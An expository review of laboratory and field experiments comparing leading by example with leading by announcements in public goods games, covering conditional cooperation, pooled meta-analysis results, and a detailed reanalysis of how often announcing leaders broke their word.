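# Leading by words versus leading by deeds in cooperation experiments

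## The public goods game and what a leader can do in it

One member of a group can try to get the others to cooperate by deeds or by words. Leading by deeds means doing her own share first, where the others can see it before they decide. Leading by words means telling the others what she is going to do, or what they ought to do, while remaining free to do something else. The choice comes up wherever people share a benefit that each would rather let the others provide. Countries face it over the climate, and so do AI companies, which publish safety statements and sometimes delay a product at their own expense.

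The effect of a good example is hard to judge from everyday life, because people who set one tend to differ from those around them in other ways too. *Leading-by-example* (Eisenkopf and Kölpin, 2023), a pooled analysis of 14 laboratory studies, gives this as a reason to prefer experiments, where a random draw can decide who leads.

Most of the experiments use the public goods game. Each of N players receives an endowment, a sum of money or tokens, at the start of a round. She can keep it or put some or all of it into a common pot. Every unit in the pot then pays q units to every player, whoever put it there. If player i has an endowment e and contributes c<sub>i</sub>, she earns

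$$\pi_i = e - c_i + q\,(c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_N)$$

that is, what she kept plus her return from the whole pot. The return per unit, q, lies below 1 and above 1/N. Because it is below 1, a player who gives a unit gets less than a unit back. Because it is above 1/N, the group as a whole gets more than a unit back.

Koukoumelis, Levati and Weisser (2009), in *Leading by Words*, used four players, an endowment of 25 and a q of 0.4. A token that a player gives costs her 0.6 on balance and puts 1.6 into the hands of the group. If players either give everything or keep everything, these are the possible earnings:

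| Players who give all 25 | Each giver earns | Each keeper earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 25 |
| 1 | 10 | 35 |
| 2 | 20 | 45 |
| 3 | 30 | 55 |
| 4 | 40 | – |

Everyone does better when all give (40 each) than when all keep (25 each). But a player who switches from giving to keeping gains 15, whatever the other three do. A lone giver gets 10, and a free rider among three givers gets 55.

### Why selfish players give nothing, with or without a leader

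Suppose all four players care only about their own earnings, and each knows this about the others. If they choose at the same time, each keeps her 25. Repeating the game does not help if everyone knows when it ends. In the last round, contributing cannot influence later rounds, so everyone keeps her 25. Players can foresee this in the round before, so they have no reason to build a good reputation and they keep their 25 then too, and so on back to the first round. Economists call this reasoning backward induction.

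Now one player contributes first, in view of the others. Even if she gives her 25, each of the three followers still earns 15 more by keeping their 25 than by giving it, so they all keep it. The leader can work this out beforehand. She would end up with 10 if she gave and 25 if she didn't, so she keeps hers too.

An announcement changes even less. The leader says that she will give 25, and then all four players choose at once. Her statement doesn't change anyone's earnings, so the followers keep their money, and so does she. Since nobody will react to what she says, she has no reason to prefer a true announcement to a false one. Talk that costs nothing and binds nobody is called cheap talk.

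The argument requires a known last round, which not every experiment has. Pogrebna, Krantz and colleagues (2011), in *Words versus actions as a means to influence cooperation*, ran 20 rounds but told participants only that this part of the session would take no more than 30 minutes. They argue that backward induction still applies, because everyone knew that the game was finite and short. This is debatable, because without a known last round players have no fixed point from which to reason backward, and in open-ended games even selfish players can sometimes sustain cooperation by threatening to stop cooperating.

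Still, in the standard version of the game, neither a leader's deed nor a leader's word is predicted to affect selfish players. If either one raises contributions in the laboratory, at least some players must care about something besides their own earnings, or expect that others do.

### Conditional cooperation

The usual candidate is the conditional cooperator, a person who gives more when she sees others give more or expects them to. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, measured how common such people are. They put 44 students in Zurich into groups of four, gave each student 20 tokens, set q at 0.4, and had them play once. Each student first chose an ordinary contribution. Then she filled in a table with her contribution for every possible average contribution of the other three, from 0 to 20. In each group, a die roll picked one member whose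 contribution was taken from her table, while the other three gave their ordinary contributions. A selfish player should enter 0 in all 21 places. Because the group would not meet again, a student who entered anything else could not have been building a reputation.

Half of the students (22) gave more as the others gave more. Thirteen wrote zeros throughout. Six matched the others up to about 10 tokens and then gave less as the others gave more, and the remaining three fitted none of these patterns. Only four students matched the others exactly at every level. Among the conditional cooperators, just 11.9% of the entries lay above the average that the others gave, so most of those who deviated from exact matching gave less than the others. The sample is small and comes from one university, but the pattern accounts for why contributions start at a middling level and then fall in nearly all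 repeated public goods games. If people give a little less than they see others give, and a third of the group gives nothing, the average falls from round to round. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, later traced the decline to this imperfect matching.

*What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* points out that a person who gives out of altruism, or for the pleasure of giving, should give the same amount in this game whatever the others do. A leader's contribution would therefore not change hers. A conditional cooperator may give more if the leader does, so even a selfish leader has a reason to go first.

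The arithmetic of that reason is simple. In the game with four players, a leader who contributes 25 loses 15 on her own contribution. She gets back 0.4 for every token that her example draws from the followers, so she comes out ahead once the three of them together add more than 37.5 tokens, or 12.5 each. That is half of what she gave. The amount by which a follower's contribution rises for each unit the leader contributes is the matching rate, and leading pays in money only if it exceeds

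$$\frac{1-q}{q\,(N-1)}$$

The threshold is 0.5 here. With six players, it is 0.8 when q is 0.2, as in one study in Eisenkopf and Kölpin's pool, and 0.2 when q is 0.5, as in another. So the game's parameters alone can make leading by example a poor investment in one laboratory and a good one in another.

Eisenkopf and Kölpin also offer a small model of why followers respond. All players dislike earning less than the others, and some, the conditional cooperators, also dislike earning more. Each player gives either the whole endowment or nothing. A conditional cooperator gives only if she expects few enough free riders in her group, because she earns less than a free rider when she gives. Once she sees the leader give, she knows that one other member is contributing, so she will give even if she expects a larger share of free riders among the rest.

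Suppose, for example, that there are four players, q is 0.4, and each token by which a player trails the others on average hurts her as much as losing 0.9 tokens. Conditional cooperators mind being ahead just as much. When everyone chooses at once, conditional cooperators can sustain giving only if they expect fewer than about 17% free riders. That limit rises to 25% after a leader has given, and they give nothing after a leader has kept her money. The leader will give if she expects fewer than about 29% free riders, even if she does not mind being ahead, because she gives to draw the others in. So if people expect 20% free riders, nobody gives without a leader, but a leader will give and the conditional cooperators will follow.

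The model covers only deeds. An announcement could reassure a conditional cooperator in the same way, but only as far as she believes it, which depends on what the speaker would gain by lying. The simple prediction may also leave out other reasons people cooperate. Some people dislike breaking their word, and Koukoumelis and colleagues suggest that a message may work even without a promise, by pointing out how much everyone gains if all contribute or by reminding people of a rule of cooperation they already accept.

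### Five things a leader can do

Experiments differ in what they let the leader do, and papers use the same word for different things. One round of the game with four players and 25 tokens is enough to show how these actions differ. The leader in this example is called Ada.

Ada can lead by example by contributing first. She puts 25 in the pot and cannot take it back. The other three see this and then choose how much to contribute. If they keep their money, she earns 10 and they earn 35 each.

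A leader can make an **announcement**, which some papers call a pledge. Ada tells the others that she will contribute 25, and then all four choose at once. She is still free to give 25, 5 or nothing. If the three followers believe her and give everything while she gives nothing, she earns 55 and they earn 30 each. If she had kept her word, all four would have earned 40.

**A recommendation.** Ada tells the others to contribute 25 each. She doesn't say what she will contribute herself, so she can fail to follow her own advice but cannot break her word, as she could after announcing her own contribution. In *Leadership, cheap talk and really cheap talk*, Levy, Padgitt and colleagues (2011) had either a person or a computer make such suggestions, to test whether only the number matters or also who proposes it.

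**A free-form message.** Ada writes what she likes. Her text may contain an announcement ("I'm putting in everything"), a recommendation, an explanation of the payoffs, or all three. She can therefore convey more, but her message is harder to interpret. Koukoumelis and colleagues gave the writer up to four minutes and barred her from identifying herself, threatening the others or promising them side payments. They screened every message for violations before sending it.

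**A message followed by a visible contribution.** Ada recommends 25 and then contributes 10. The others see both before they choose, so they can compare what she said with what she did. Houser, Levy and colleagues (2014) studied this combination in *Raising the price of talk*. Their leaders sent suggestions, and the experimenters varied how easily the group could learn what the leader had done.

Researchers measure the effect of each of these instruments by comparing it with a control in which nobody leads and all players choose simultaneously.

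### How the experiments differ

Two studies can use the same instrument and still give the leader different tasks, partly because their games differ in size. In Eisenkopf and Kölpin's pool, groups had three, four or six members, games lasted 10 to 20 rounds, and q ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. Four other design choices bear more directly on leadership.

The first is how the leader is chosen. The experimenter picks an assigned leader, normally at random, while a voluntary leader chooses to lead. People who choose to lead are often more cooperative to begin with, so a study with only volunteers would mix a selection effect (cooperative people volunteer to go first) with an institutional effect (people contribute more when they have to go first). Dannenberg (2015), in *Leading by example versus leading by words in voluntary contribution experiments*, ran both kinds of treatment and could therefore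 separate the two effects.

Leaders can also be fixed or rotating. Koukoumelis and colleagues kept the same writer throughout the game, while Pogrebna and colleagues drew a new leader in every round from a group that stayed together. A fixed leader who breaks a promise bears the consequences in the next round, while a rotating leader may not lead again for several rounds. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments* (Güth, Levati and colleagues, 2007) compared the two and found no significant difference in contributions. In Eisenkopf and Kölpin's pooled data, groups with changing leaders contributed 13 to 17 percentage points less of their endowment than groups with a fixed one.

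Feedback after a round matters mostly when the leader makes an announcement, because followers can then find out what the leader gave only after they have chosen, if at all, whereas a leader who contributes first shows them beforehand. Pogrebna and colleagues showed everyone, after each round, the leader's announcement and each player's contribution under a label that stayed the same through the game, so a follower could recognise a leader who had misled the group before. Koukoumelis and colleagues listed the contributions from highest to lowest without saying whose they were. A follower who saw 25, 25, 25 and 0 knew that someone had kept everything but not whether it was the author of the message. In a game played only once, this feedback can't influence a follower's choice.

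The last choice is whether contributions are graded or all-or-nothing. Most experiments allow any amount up to the endowment. Pogrebna and colleagues allowed only everything or nothing, which they expected to reduce careless errors and keep the decision simple. They also wanted a broken announcement to be serious, because a leader who announces her whole endowment and gives half does less damage to her reputation than one who gives nothing. But the restriction rules out the response that the Zurich students favoured, which was to follow but give somewhat less. A follower who would have answered 25 tokens with 15 has to give everything or nothing.

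## How a leader's visible contribution changes what followers give

Followers respond to a leader's deed, although selfish players would ignore it. Eisenkopf and Kölpin pooled individual decisions from 14 experiments in which a random draw picked the leader and the groups stayed together throughout. Groups without a leader contributed 37.9% of their endowments on average, and groups with one contributed 50.7%. In the groups with a leader, leaders gave 59.6% and followers 47.8%.

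These averages are not quite comparable, because three of the 14 experiments had no simultaneous control. In the other eleven, which had 369 groups (179 without a leader and 190 with one), a leader raised contributions by 12.7 percentage points, or by 11 points after adjustment for group size, q and other features of the game. The standard errors are 2.5 to 3 points. The gain also lasted, as contributions fell by about one point per round without a leader and roughly half as fast with one.

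Almost half of the groups (164 of 369) come from three of the eleven experiments, all of which Eisenkopf worked on. The largest of the three, by Eisenkopf and Walter (2021), has 80 groups and a gain of 26 points. Without that experiment, the slower decline is no longer statistically significant, and the estimated gain at the start of play is 6 to 11 points.

The results also vary a great deal between experiments. Groups with a leader gave somewhat less than groups without one in Gächter and Renner (2014), *Leaders as Role Models for the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, in Gürerk and colleagues (2018), and in the treatment of Rivas and Sutter (2011) that had assigned leaders. Sahin and colleagues (2015) found a small gain, as did Yu and Kocher (2020) in *Leading by example in a public goods experiment with benefit heterogeneity*, where two of the four members received 0.8 from each unit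 in the pot and the other two received 0.4. The contributions below are percentages of the endowment, as Eisenkopf and Kölpin calculated them.

| Experiment | Players | q | Groups without / with a leader | Given without a leader | Given with a leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenkopf and Walter | 3 | 0.5 | 40 / 40 | 24.0 | 50.2 |
| Eisenkopf and Kölpin's own, small groups | 3 | 0.5 | 20 / 20 | 38.4 | 52.4 |
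| Güth and colleagues | 4 | 0.4 | 14 / 14 | 40.2 | 52.4 |
| Yu and Kocher | 4 | 0.4 or 0.8 | 12 / 23 | 36.0 | 43.3 |
| Sahin and colleagues | 6 | 0.2 | 8 / 14 | 68.2 | 73.1 |
| Gächter and Renner | 4 | 0.4 | 12 / 12 | 51.2 | 48.2 |
| Eisenkopf and Kölpin's own, large groups | 6 | 0.5 | 9 / 11 | 77.3 | 72.7 |
| Rivas and Sutter | 4 | 0.4 | 14 / 14 | 40.0 | 35.0 |
| Gürerk and colleagues | 4 | 0.4 | 12 / 12 | 56.3 | 48.8 |

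The remaining three experiments, including Dannenberg's, all found gains of 17 points or more, so eight of the twelve comparisons show a gain and four show a loss. Groups vary so much that, with a dozen or so per condition, the standard error of a difference is 8 to 11 points, and none of the four losses is distinguishable from zero by itself. Still, four losses in twelve would be somewhat unusual if the true gain were 12 points in every game. The controls in Güth and colleagues and in Rivas and Sutter have the same number of groups, mean and spread, so they may be the same 14 groups counted twice.

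In three of the four losses, groups without a leader already gave more than half of their endowments, which left a leader less to add. This may also be why the pooled gain shrinks with group size, from about 17 points in groups of three to 11 in groups of four and nothing in groups of six. Only two experiments had groups of six, and in both the control groups gave more than two thirds.

### How the deed changes what followers expect

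In Eisenkopf and Kölpin's model, a leader's contribution raises the share of free riders that a conditional cooperator will tolerate. If x is her limit when everyone chooses at once, her limit for the remaining N − 2 followers is

$$x_{\text{leader gave}} = x \cdot \frac{N-1}{N-2}$$

The limit doubles in a group of three, rises by half in a group of four, and rises by a quarter in a group of six, so a single contribution should reassure followers less as the group grows. The pooled data fit this prediction, with each additional member lowering the matching rate by 0.07 to 0.10.

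The model assumes that everyone already knows how common free riders are in the population, so the leader's contribution removes a follower's doubt only about the leader. But a follower may also draw conclusions about the other followers, either because the leader's generosity suggests that the population is more cooperative than the follower thought or because the follower expects the others to respond to the same example.

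Gächter and Renner measured these expectations. They put 96 students at the University of Erfurt into 24 groups of four, half of which had a leader. The groups played ten rounds with 20 tokens and a q of 0.4. In every round, each follower saw the leader's contribution and then guessed how much the other two followers would give on average. Accurate guesses earned extra money.

In the first round, followers expected more of each other when the leader had given more, and they gave about what they expected. The same held in the tenth round, when nobody had any strategic reason left to please the leader. People with the same expectations contributed about the same amount whether or not their group had a leader. So the leader seems to have changed what followers expected, not how willing they were to cooperate at a given expectation. Part of the match between expectations and contributions may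 arise because people who intend to give tend to assume that others will too.

After the first round, a follower's guess was 0.37 tokens higher for each extra token the leader contributed, and 0.52 tokens higher for each extra token in the other followers' average from the round before. Gächter and Renner conclude that a leader can hardly repair a bad start, because by then the followers are watching each other. Groups' later contributions did correlate with their first-round contributions, but the evidence for this is weaker with a leader (a correlation of 0.56 across 12 groups, p = 0.056) than without one (0.70, p = 0.011).

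Their estimates allow a rough calculation of how much more followers give when the leader gives one more token. Followers gave about 0.92 tokens for each token they expected from the others. If the leader gives one more token in a middle round, each follower should then give about 0.34 tokens more in that round (0.373 × 0.918). The followers notice each other's larger contributions, so they expect more and give 0.19 more in the next round and 0.11 more in the one after. If the game goes on long enough, each follower's extra contributions add up to about 0.78 tokens. If the leader gives the extra token in the last round, each follower gives only 0.34 more, because there are no later rounds in which followers can react to each other.

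These leaders did not raise average contributions. Groups with a leader gave 9.64 tokens per person and groups without one gave 10.24 (p = 0.60). One reason is that leaders' first contributions ranged from 5 tokens to 20, and followers went along with the low ones as well as the high ones, so contributions differed more between groups with a leader than between groups without one. Leaders were also conditional cooperators. They gave about what they expected from their followers, or somewhat more, but followers gave 1.63 tokens less than the leader on average, and the leaders then cut their contributions as the rounds went by. An experiment can therefore find that followers respond strongly to leaders but that average contributions do not rise, because random assignment produces timid leaders as well as generous ones.

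Followers may also disagree about what a fair response to the example is. In Yu and Kocher's experiment, when the leader had the high return, followers with the low return gave less in response than the other high-return member did. A member who gets half as much from the pot can reasonably think she should give less. Contributions with assigned leaders did not differ significantly from those in the control until Yu and Kocher combined the treatments with high-return and low-return leaders, and then only marginally.

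### When giving pays the leader

With four players and a q of 0.4, a leader breaks even at a matching rate of 0.5. Eisenkopf and Kölpin estimate that followers' contributions rise by 0.68 to 0.71 units for each unit the leader gives, which is above this threshold. The comparison looks different in other games, because both the threshold and the estimated matching rate change with the size of the group:

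| Game | Matching rate at which the leader breaks even | Matching rate estimated for that group size |
|---|---|---|
| 3 players, q = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75–0.80 |
| 4 players, q = 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.68–0.70 |
| 6 players, q = 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.50–0.54 |
| 6 players, q = 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.50–0.54 |

On these figures, leading by example pays the leader in every game except the last, which Sahin and colleagues used. Yet their leaders gave 85.5% of their endowments, more than leaders in any other experiment in the pool. These leaders probably either gave for reasons other than money or expected their followers to give much more than they did.

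The estimated matching rates are weaker evidence that followers respond to leaders than they appear to be. Although the experimenters chose the leaders at random, each leader decided how much to give. By round seven, a leader has watched her followers for six rounds, and she will probably keep giving if they are cooperative and stop if they are free riders. Leaders' and followers' contributions would then be correlated across groups even if every follower ignored the leader. Experiments that ask followers in advance how they would respond to each possible contribution avoid this problem. Eisenkopf and Kölpin cite three of them, and all three found that followers give more when the leader gives more.

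A leader also can't learn much about her own group from an average matching rate. Suppose that conditional cooperators match her in full and free riders give nothing. With three followers, the matching rate is 0.33 if one is a conditional cooperator and 0.67 if two are. She loses money in the first case and gains in the second, and she can't know beforehand which group she is in. The pooled rate can also understate the return from leading, because it compares contributions within a single round and can miss what an early contribution brings in later, as in the calculation from Gächter and Renner's estimates.

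*Leading-by-example in public goods experiments* (Eichenseer, 2023), a separate meta-analysis, reports that followers contribute about 79% of what the leader contributes. This agrees with Eisenkopf and Kölpin's averages (47.8 is 80% of 59.6), but it is a ratio of contribution levels, so it cannot be compared with the break-even threshold. Followers who always give 12 tokens, whatever the leader gives, contribute 80% as much as a leader who gives 15, but their matching rate is zero.

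If everyone gives the pooled average for her role in a game with four players, 25 tokens each and a q of 0.4, the leader earns 30.4 tokens, each follower 33.4, and a player in a group without a leader 30.7. The leader earns less than her followers, which Gächter and Renner call the leader's curse, but about as much as she would have if nobody had led. Eichenseer also finds that leaders are usually no worse off than the average player in a simultaneous game. The calculation is only illustrative, since the pooled averages come from games of different sizes. The gap in giving between leaders and followers can be much wider. In Moxnes and van der Heijden (2003), leaders gave 85% of their endowments and followers 25%.

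This distribution of the gains matters when leading is voluntary. Volunteers may be scarce if everybody wants the group to have a leader but would rather follow, and Eichenseer finds that only a small proportion of group members are willing to lead. In one of Yu and Kocher's treatments, all four members could offer to lead. Low-return members who did so raised contributions significantly, but their followers gave much less than they did, and fewer low-return members volunteered as the game went on. Groups without a volunteer contributed very little.

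### Leaders with real authority

Leaders in laboratory experiments are strangers picked by a computer. Jack and Recalde (2014), in *Leadership and the voluntary provision of public goods*, studied leaders whom people knew, in 52 communities in rural Bolivia. The 580 participants earned 10 bolivianos for attending and 35 for filling in a questionnaire, together a day's wage for farm work. They could then give some of this money towards environmental education books for the local school, at 10 bolivianos a book. In some sessions everyone gave in private. In others, either the elected community president or a randomly chosen resident first announced a contribution while putting it in an envelope, and the rest then gave in private. Each community took part in only one session, in groups of four to six.

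Sessions in which the president went first collected 9.4 bolivianos more than sessions without a leader, or about one book's worth, after adjustment for differences between communities and participants (standard error 5.2). Having a randomly picked resident go first had no effect on the total. Most of the gain was the president's own contribution. In the raw averages, presidents gave 14.3 bolivianos when they led, while their followers gave 7.8, the same as participants in sessions without a leader.

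Compared with participants who had no leader, followers were 15 percentage points more likely to give 10 or more bolivianos when the president gave at least 10, and 18 points less likely when the president gave less than 10. The two reactions largely cancel in the average, as they may have done in Erfurt. Followers of random residents reacted in a similar way but more weakly, and the difference between the two kinds of leader is not statistically significant. So the experiment gives good evidence that presidents gave more when they had to lead, and weaker evidence that their example influenced others more than an ordinary resident's did. The eight presidents who gave in private gave no more than their neighbours. Jack and Recalde also could not vary how much a leader gave, so a generous president may differ from a stingy one in other ways that followers care about.

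People might also have taken a president's contribution as a sign of the books' value. Someone who knows what a public good is worth is unlikely to give much to a worthless one, so uninformed people can learn from what she gives. *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games* proposes separating this effect from reciprocity, the wish to answer generosity with generosity, by comparing groups in which the leader knows more than the followers with groups in which everyone knows the same. If the example works equally well in both, reciprocity is the more likely explanation. Jack and Recalde let half of their participants inspect the books beforehand. Followers who had not seen the books reacted more strongly to the president's contribution, but those who had seen them reacted too, so information can be only part of the effect. Who led also mattered. Random residents who resembled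 the presidents in education, wealth and a few other respects had about as much influence as the presidents.

In *The Ripple Effect of Managerial Behavior*, Nguyen and Kim studied this question in 320 small Vietnamese firms with a median of seven employees. Managers and employees played the same one-shot game in groups of three, with 50 points each and a pot that the experimenters doubled and split equally (a q of 2/3). The managers played first, among themselves, and collected their earnings. The employees played a month or more later, and in most firms they first saw what a manager had given. Unlike in laboratory experiments on leading by example, the manager's points never went into the employees' pot, and the employees' choices could not change the manager's earnings. An employee who saw a generous contribution learned what a manager thought worth doing, but had no guarantee that anyone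 in her own group would contribute.

Nguyen and Kim randomly assigned the firms to four conditions. In 79 firms, employees saw no example, and in 76 they saw the contribution of a manager from another firm. In the other two conditions, employees saw their own manager's contribution, knowing it was their manager's in 84 firms but not in 81. Managers gave 24.7 points on average. Compared with managers in the firms without an example, those who knew their own employees would see their contribution gave 3.75 points more if it was anonymous and 3.58 more if it carried their name (both standard errors are about 1.5). Managers whose contribution would be shown to employees of another firm gave 1.8 points more, which is not statistically significant.

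A matching rate can overstate the effect of a leader's example. Employees who saw no example still gave 0.25 points more for every point their manager had given, which the manager's contribution can't have caused. Presumably cooperative managers run, or hire for, cooperative firms. Compared with this baseline, the matching rate was 0.48 higher where employees saw their own manager's contribution anonymously, 0.35 higher where they knew whose it was, and a statistically insignificant 0.18 higher where it came from a stranger.

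Nguyen and Kim infer that employees follow their own manager more than somebody else's, and follow him most when they don't know who he is, because a named manager might be trying to look good. But the 0.25 that comes from working in the same firm should not apply to a stranger's contribution. If the figure for strangers refers to the contribution that the employees actually saw, the whole 0.43 (0.25 + 0.18) is a response to the example. The responses are then 0.48 to their own unnamed manager, 0.35 to their own named manager and 0.43 to a stranger, which is little sign that it mattered whose example it was. Nguyen and Kim also do not report whether employees who saw an example gave more on average than those who saw none, the comparison that would show whether the examples raised cooperation.

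They also report that, a year later, sales per employee were higher in firms whose managers had set a generous example. They estimate that each extra point a manager gave went with 4.4 more units of sales per employee in firms without anonymous examples, and a further 6.6 units in firms with them. If the units are thousands of dollars, as in the paper's baseline figures, a manager who gave 8 points more (one standard deviation) would have added over 50,000 dollars in sales per employee through the anonymous example alone. That is more than the average sales per employee at the start, about 44,000 dollars, and a single choice in a short game is very unlikely to have had so large an effect.

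## An experiment in which announcements worked as well as contributions

Leading by example tends to leave the leader with less money than her followers. Announcing a contribution is free, so a leader could avoid this loss if her followers took the announcement seriously. In the Berlin experiment by Pogrebna and colleagues, groups whose leader only announced a contribution gave about as much as groups whose leader contributed first, and the announcing leaders earned more than their followers. Announcements had only small effects in *Leading by example versus leading by words in voluntary contribution experiments*, so the details of the Berlin design matter.

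The 72 participants, most of them students at Humboldt University in Berlin, came in six sessions of 12, two for each condition. A computer sorted them into groups of three that stayed together for 20 rounds. In every round each player received €10 and either put all of it in the pot or kept all of it. In the first condition, the control, the players chose simultaneously. In the second, a leader contributed first. In the third, the leader picked one of two announcements, that she was planning to contribute €0 or that she was planning to contribute €10. The computer drew a new leader in each round, and the instructions called the two roles "Type 1" and "Type 2" to avoid suggesting how a leader ought to behave. At the end the computer picked one round at random and paid everyone for that round only.

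The instructions gave a q of 2/3 and set out all the possible earnings:

| | Neither of the others gives | One of the others gives | Both of the others give |
|---|---|---|---|
| You keep your €10 | €10.00 | €16.67 | €23.33 |
| You give your €10 | €6.67 | €13.33 | €20.00 |

The published averages fit this return. If q is 2/3, the average contributions in the announcement condition would give leaders earnings of €18.20, and Pogrebna and colleagues report €18.21.

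A player who gives €10 in this game loses only €3.33, while the group as a whole gains €10. The return on giving is higher than in any three-player game in Eisenkopf and Kölpin's pool, where q never exceeded 0.5. By the break-even formula, a leader in Berlin recovers her loss at a matching rate of 0.25. Because players give all or nothing, this means her €10 must make each follower 25 percentage points more likely to give.

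### How contributions moved over the 20 rounds

Pogrebna and colleagues split the game into three phases. Each choice was either €0 or €10, so an average of €6.53 means that players gave about 65% of the time.

| Average per player, in euros | Rounds 1–6 | Rounds 7–14 | Rounds 15–20 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leader | 6.11 | 2.60 | 1.52 | 3.33 |
| Leader contributes first: everyone | 6.53 | 5.47 | 5.21 | 5.71 |
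| Leader contributes first: leaders | 5.63 | 5.31 | 4.38 | 5.13 |
| Leader contributes first: followers | 6.98 | 5.55 | 5.63 | 6.00 |
| Leader announces: everyone | 6.53 | 7.03 | 4.86 | 6.23 |
| Leader announces: leaders | 3.13 | 5.47 | 3.75 | 4.25 |
| Leader announces: followers | 8.23 | 7.81 | 5.42 | 7.21 |
| Amount that leaders announced | 7.71 | 8.59 | 7.71 | 8.06 |

In the first six rounds, having a leader made hardly any difference to total contributions. All three conditions began at 61 to 65% of the endowment. Contributions then collapsed in the groups without a leader, whose players gave 15% of the time in the last six rounds, compared with about half the time for players with a leader. Both kinds of leader seem to have slowed the usual decline without raising initial contributions.

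Total contributions were identical under announcements and deeds in rounds 1 to 6, higher under announcements in rounds 7 to 14 (€7.03 against €5.47), and no longer higher in rounds 15 to 20 (€4.86 against €5.21). Followers gave more after an announcement than after a deed from the start, but in the early rounds announcing leaders gave so little themselves, €3.13 on average, that the two effects cancelled. When these leaders gave more in the middle rounds, the followers' extra giving made the total higher than under deeds.

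Over the whole game, leaders gave €5.13 and followers €6.00 when the leader contributed first, a difference that is not statistically significant. When the leader made an announcement, leaders gave €4.25 and followers €7.21. The computer redrew the leader each round, so these last two figures come from the same 24 people, who gave less when they led than when they followed.

### Why followers gave more after words than after deeds

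Leaders who had to contribute first put in €5.13 on average, while leaders who only had to make an announcement promised €8.06. Following a referee's suggestion, Pogrebna and colleagues argue that followers gave more after announcements because the announced amounts were larger, not because announcements were more persuasive. The all-or-nothing rule probably widened the gap. A leader who would have liked to give €6 had to either risk the full €10 or let the others see a contribution of zero, while a leader making an announcement could promise €10 without having to contribute it.

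Followers matched announcements less fully than contributions. They gave €7.21 when leaders announced €8.06, or 89%, and €6.00 when leaders contributed €5.13, or 117%. The second ratio is unusual, since followers in Eichenseer's meta-analysis typically gave less than the leader. Leaders announced €7.71 in both the first and last phases, but their followers' contributions fell from €8.23 to €5.42. When leaders contributed first, followers' contributions fell less, from €6.98 to €5.63.

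Pogrebna and colleagues had expected the gap between announcements and deeds to close towards the end, when followers in both conditions gave the same. But in the last six rounds leaders still announced €7.71, while leaders who contributed first gave €4.38. The size of the announcements can therefore explain the results in the early and middle rounds but not in the last ones, when followers had apparently learned to discount the announcements.

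It is harder to tell how strongly followers reacted to a leader's deed in the same round. In a regression on the second condition, the odds that a player gave were about six times as high when the leader had given. That estimate is too high because the regression covers all 24 players in 19 rounds, including the leaders, whose contributions predict themselves perfectly.

The spread of the group totals suggests a much weaker reaction. If followers had copied the leader, totals would have clustered at €0 and €30. If group members had ignored each other and given as often as the Berlin leaders and followers did, the standard deviation of the totals would have been about €8.50. It was actually €9.19. Unless the two followers in a group tended to do the opposite of each other, a leader's €10 made each follower at most about 11 percentage points more likely to give. That is less than half of what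 a leader needs to break even within the round. In the last six rounds the two standard deviations are almost the same, so by then followers were hardly copying the leader.

This is odd, because groups with a leader who contributed first did much better than groups without one. Either something other than imitation kept their contributions up, or the difference was due to chance. Pogrebna and colleagues found that when leaders contributed first, followers were more likely to give if, in the round before, the leader had given nothing or the other two members had given little. They interpret this as followers stepping in when a leader failed, to get the best outcome for the group. But two times out of three the previous leader was now a follower, so the pattern could also come from players who kept their money when they led and gave it in the following round. In the announcement condition,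 players behaved more like ordinary conditional cooperators, giving more after rounds in which the others had given more.

### How often leaders broke their word

Eight groups played 20 rounds each, so leaders made 160 announcements. They contradicted 63 of these (39.4%). In 62 cases the leader announced €10 and gave nothing, and in one the leader announced €0 and gave €10.

The 39.4% figure makes the leaders look more reliable than they were, because it includes rounds in which they announced €0. The average announcement of €8.06 means that they announced €10 in 129 rounds and €0 in the other 31. The €0 announcements were nearly always true, but keeping them required no contribution. Leaders kept 67 of their 129 announcements of €10 and broke 62, so the statement "I am planning to contribute €10" was true 52% of the time.

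The participants' honesty varied widely, from some who never broke an announcement to some who broke every one. Six people contributed nothing whenever they led, as a purely selfish player would. In theory such a player has no reason to lie, yet all six announced a contribution at least half of the time, and two did so every time. They must have thought that the announcements would influence the others. Five of them were among the six participants who broke more than half of their announcements.

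Pogrebna and colleagues predicted that leaders would keep their word early on, to build a reputation, and break it more often towards the end. Only the second part of this prediction was right. The curve they fitted to the share of broken announcements in each round is U-shaped, starting at about 60% in the first round, falling to about 30% around round 11 and rising to just over 50% in the last. They suggest that leaders did not at first expect to lead often, then noticed the damage to their reputations and repaired them, and finally exploited them as the end approached. They also allow that the leaders may have behaved irrationally.

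The U-shaped curve accounts for only 41% of the variation between rounds, and each point on it comes from eight announcements. The phase averages imply that leaders broke at least 22 of the first 48 announcements (46%), 20 of the next 64 (31%) and 19 of the last 48 (40%). These shares are close enough that the U shape may be partly noise. The rate was highest at the start, which is notable because leaders then had the most rounds left in which a broken announcement could count against them.

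### What an announcement earned the leader

Leaders who made announcements earned €18.21 per round on average, and their followers earned €15.23. When leaders led by deeds, they earned €16.33 and their followers €15.45, a difference that is not statistically significant. By the payoff formula, members of groups without a leader earned €13.33 on average.

Followers earned about as much when the leader made an announcement as when she contributed first, while the leader earned almost €2 more with an announcement. Followers also earned more than players without a leader, although almost half of the promised contributions never came. Their gain came mostly from each other's contributions. When both followers believe an announcement and contribute but the leader keeps her €10, each follower earns €13.33 and she earns €23.33. If she kept her word, all three would earn €20. Because both followers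 contributed, neither ended up worse off than an average player in the control.

A leader who overstates her contribution arguably helps her group, because she draws the others into giving and they profit from each other's contributions even if she adds none of her own. This works only while they keep believing her. Rotating the role also made the arrangement less unfair. Each player led about seven times over 20 rounds, so those who lost as followers usually had a turn in the better-paid role.

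### What broken announcements cost

In Pogrebna and colleagues' experiment, followers seem to have kept track of whether leaders did what they had announced. In the regression for the announcement condition, the odds that a player gave were less than half as high if the previous round's leader had broken her announcement. The leader had usually changed since then, so the researchers conclude that one leader's broken word damages trust in later leaders.

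They also counted how many announcements each leader had broken so far. Followers, who could recognise a leader by her label, gave less in total to leaders who had broken more (p < 0.004, controlling for the round).

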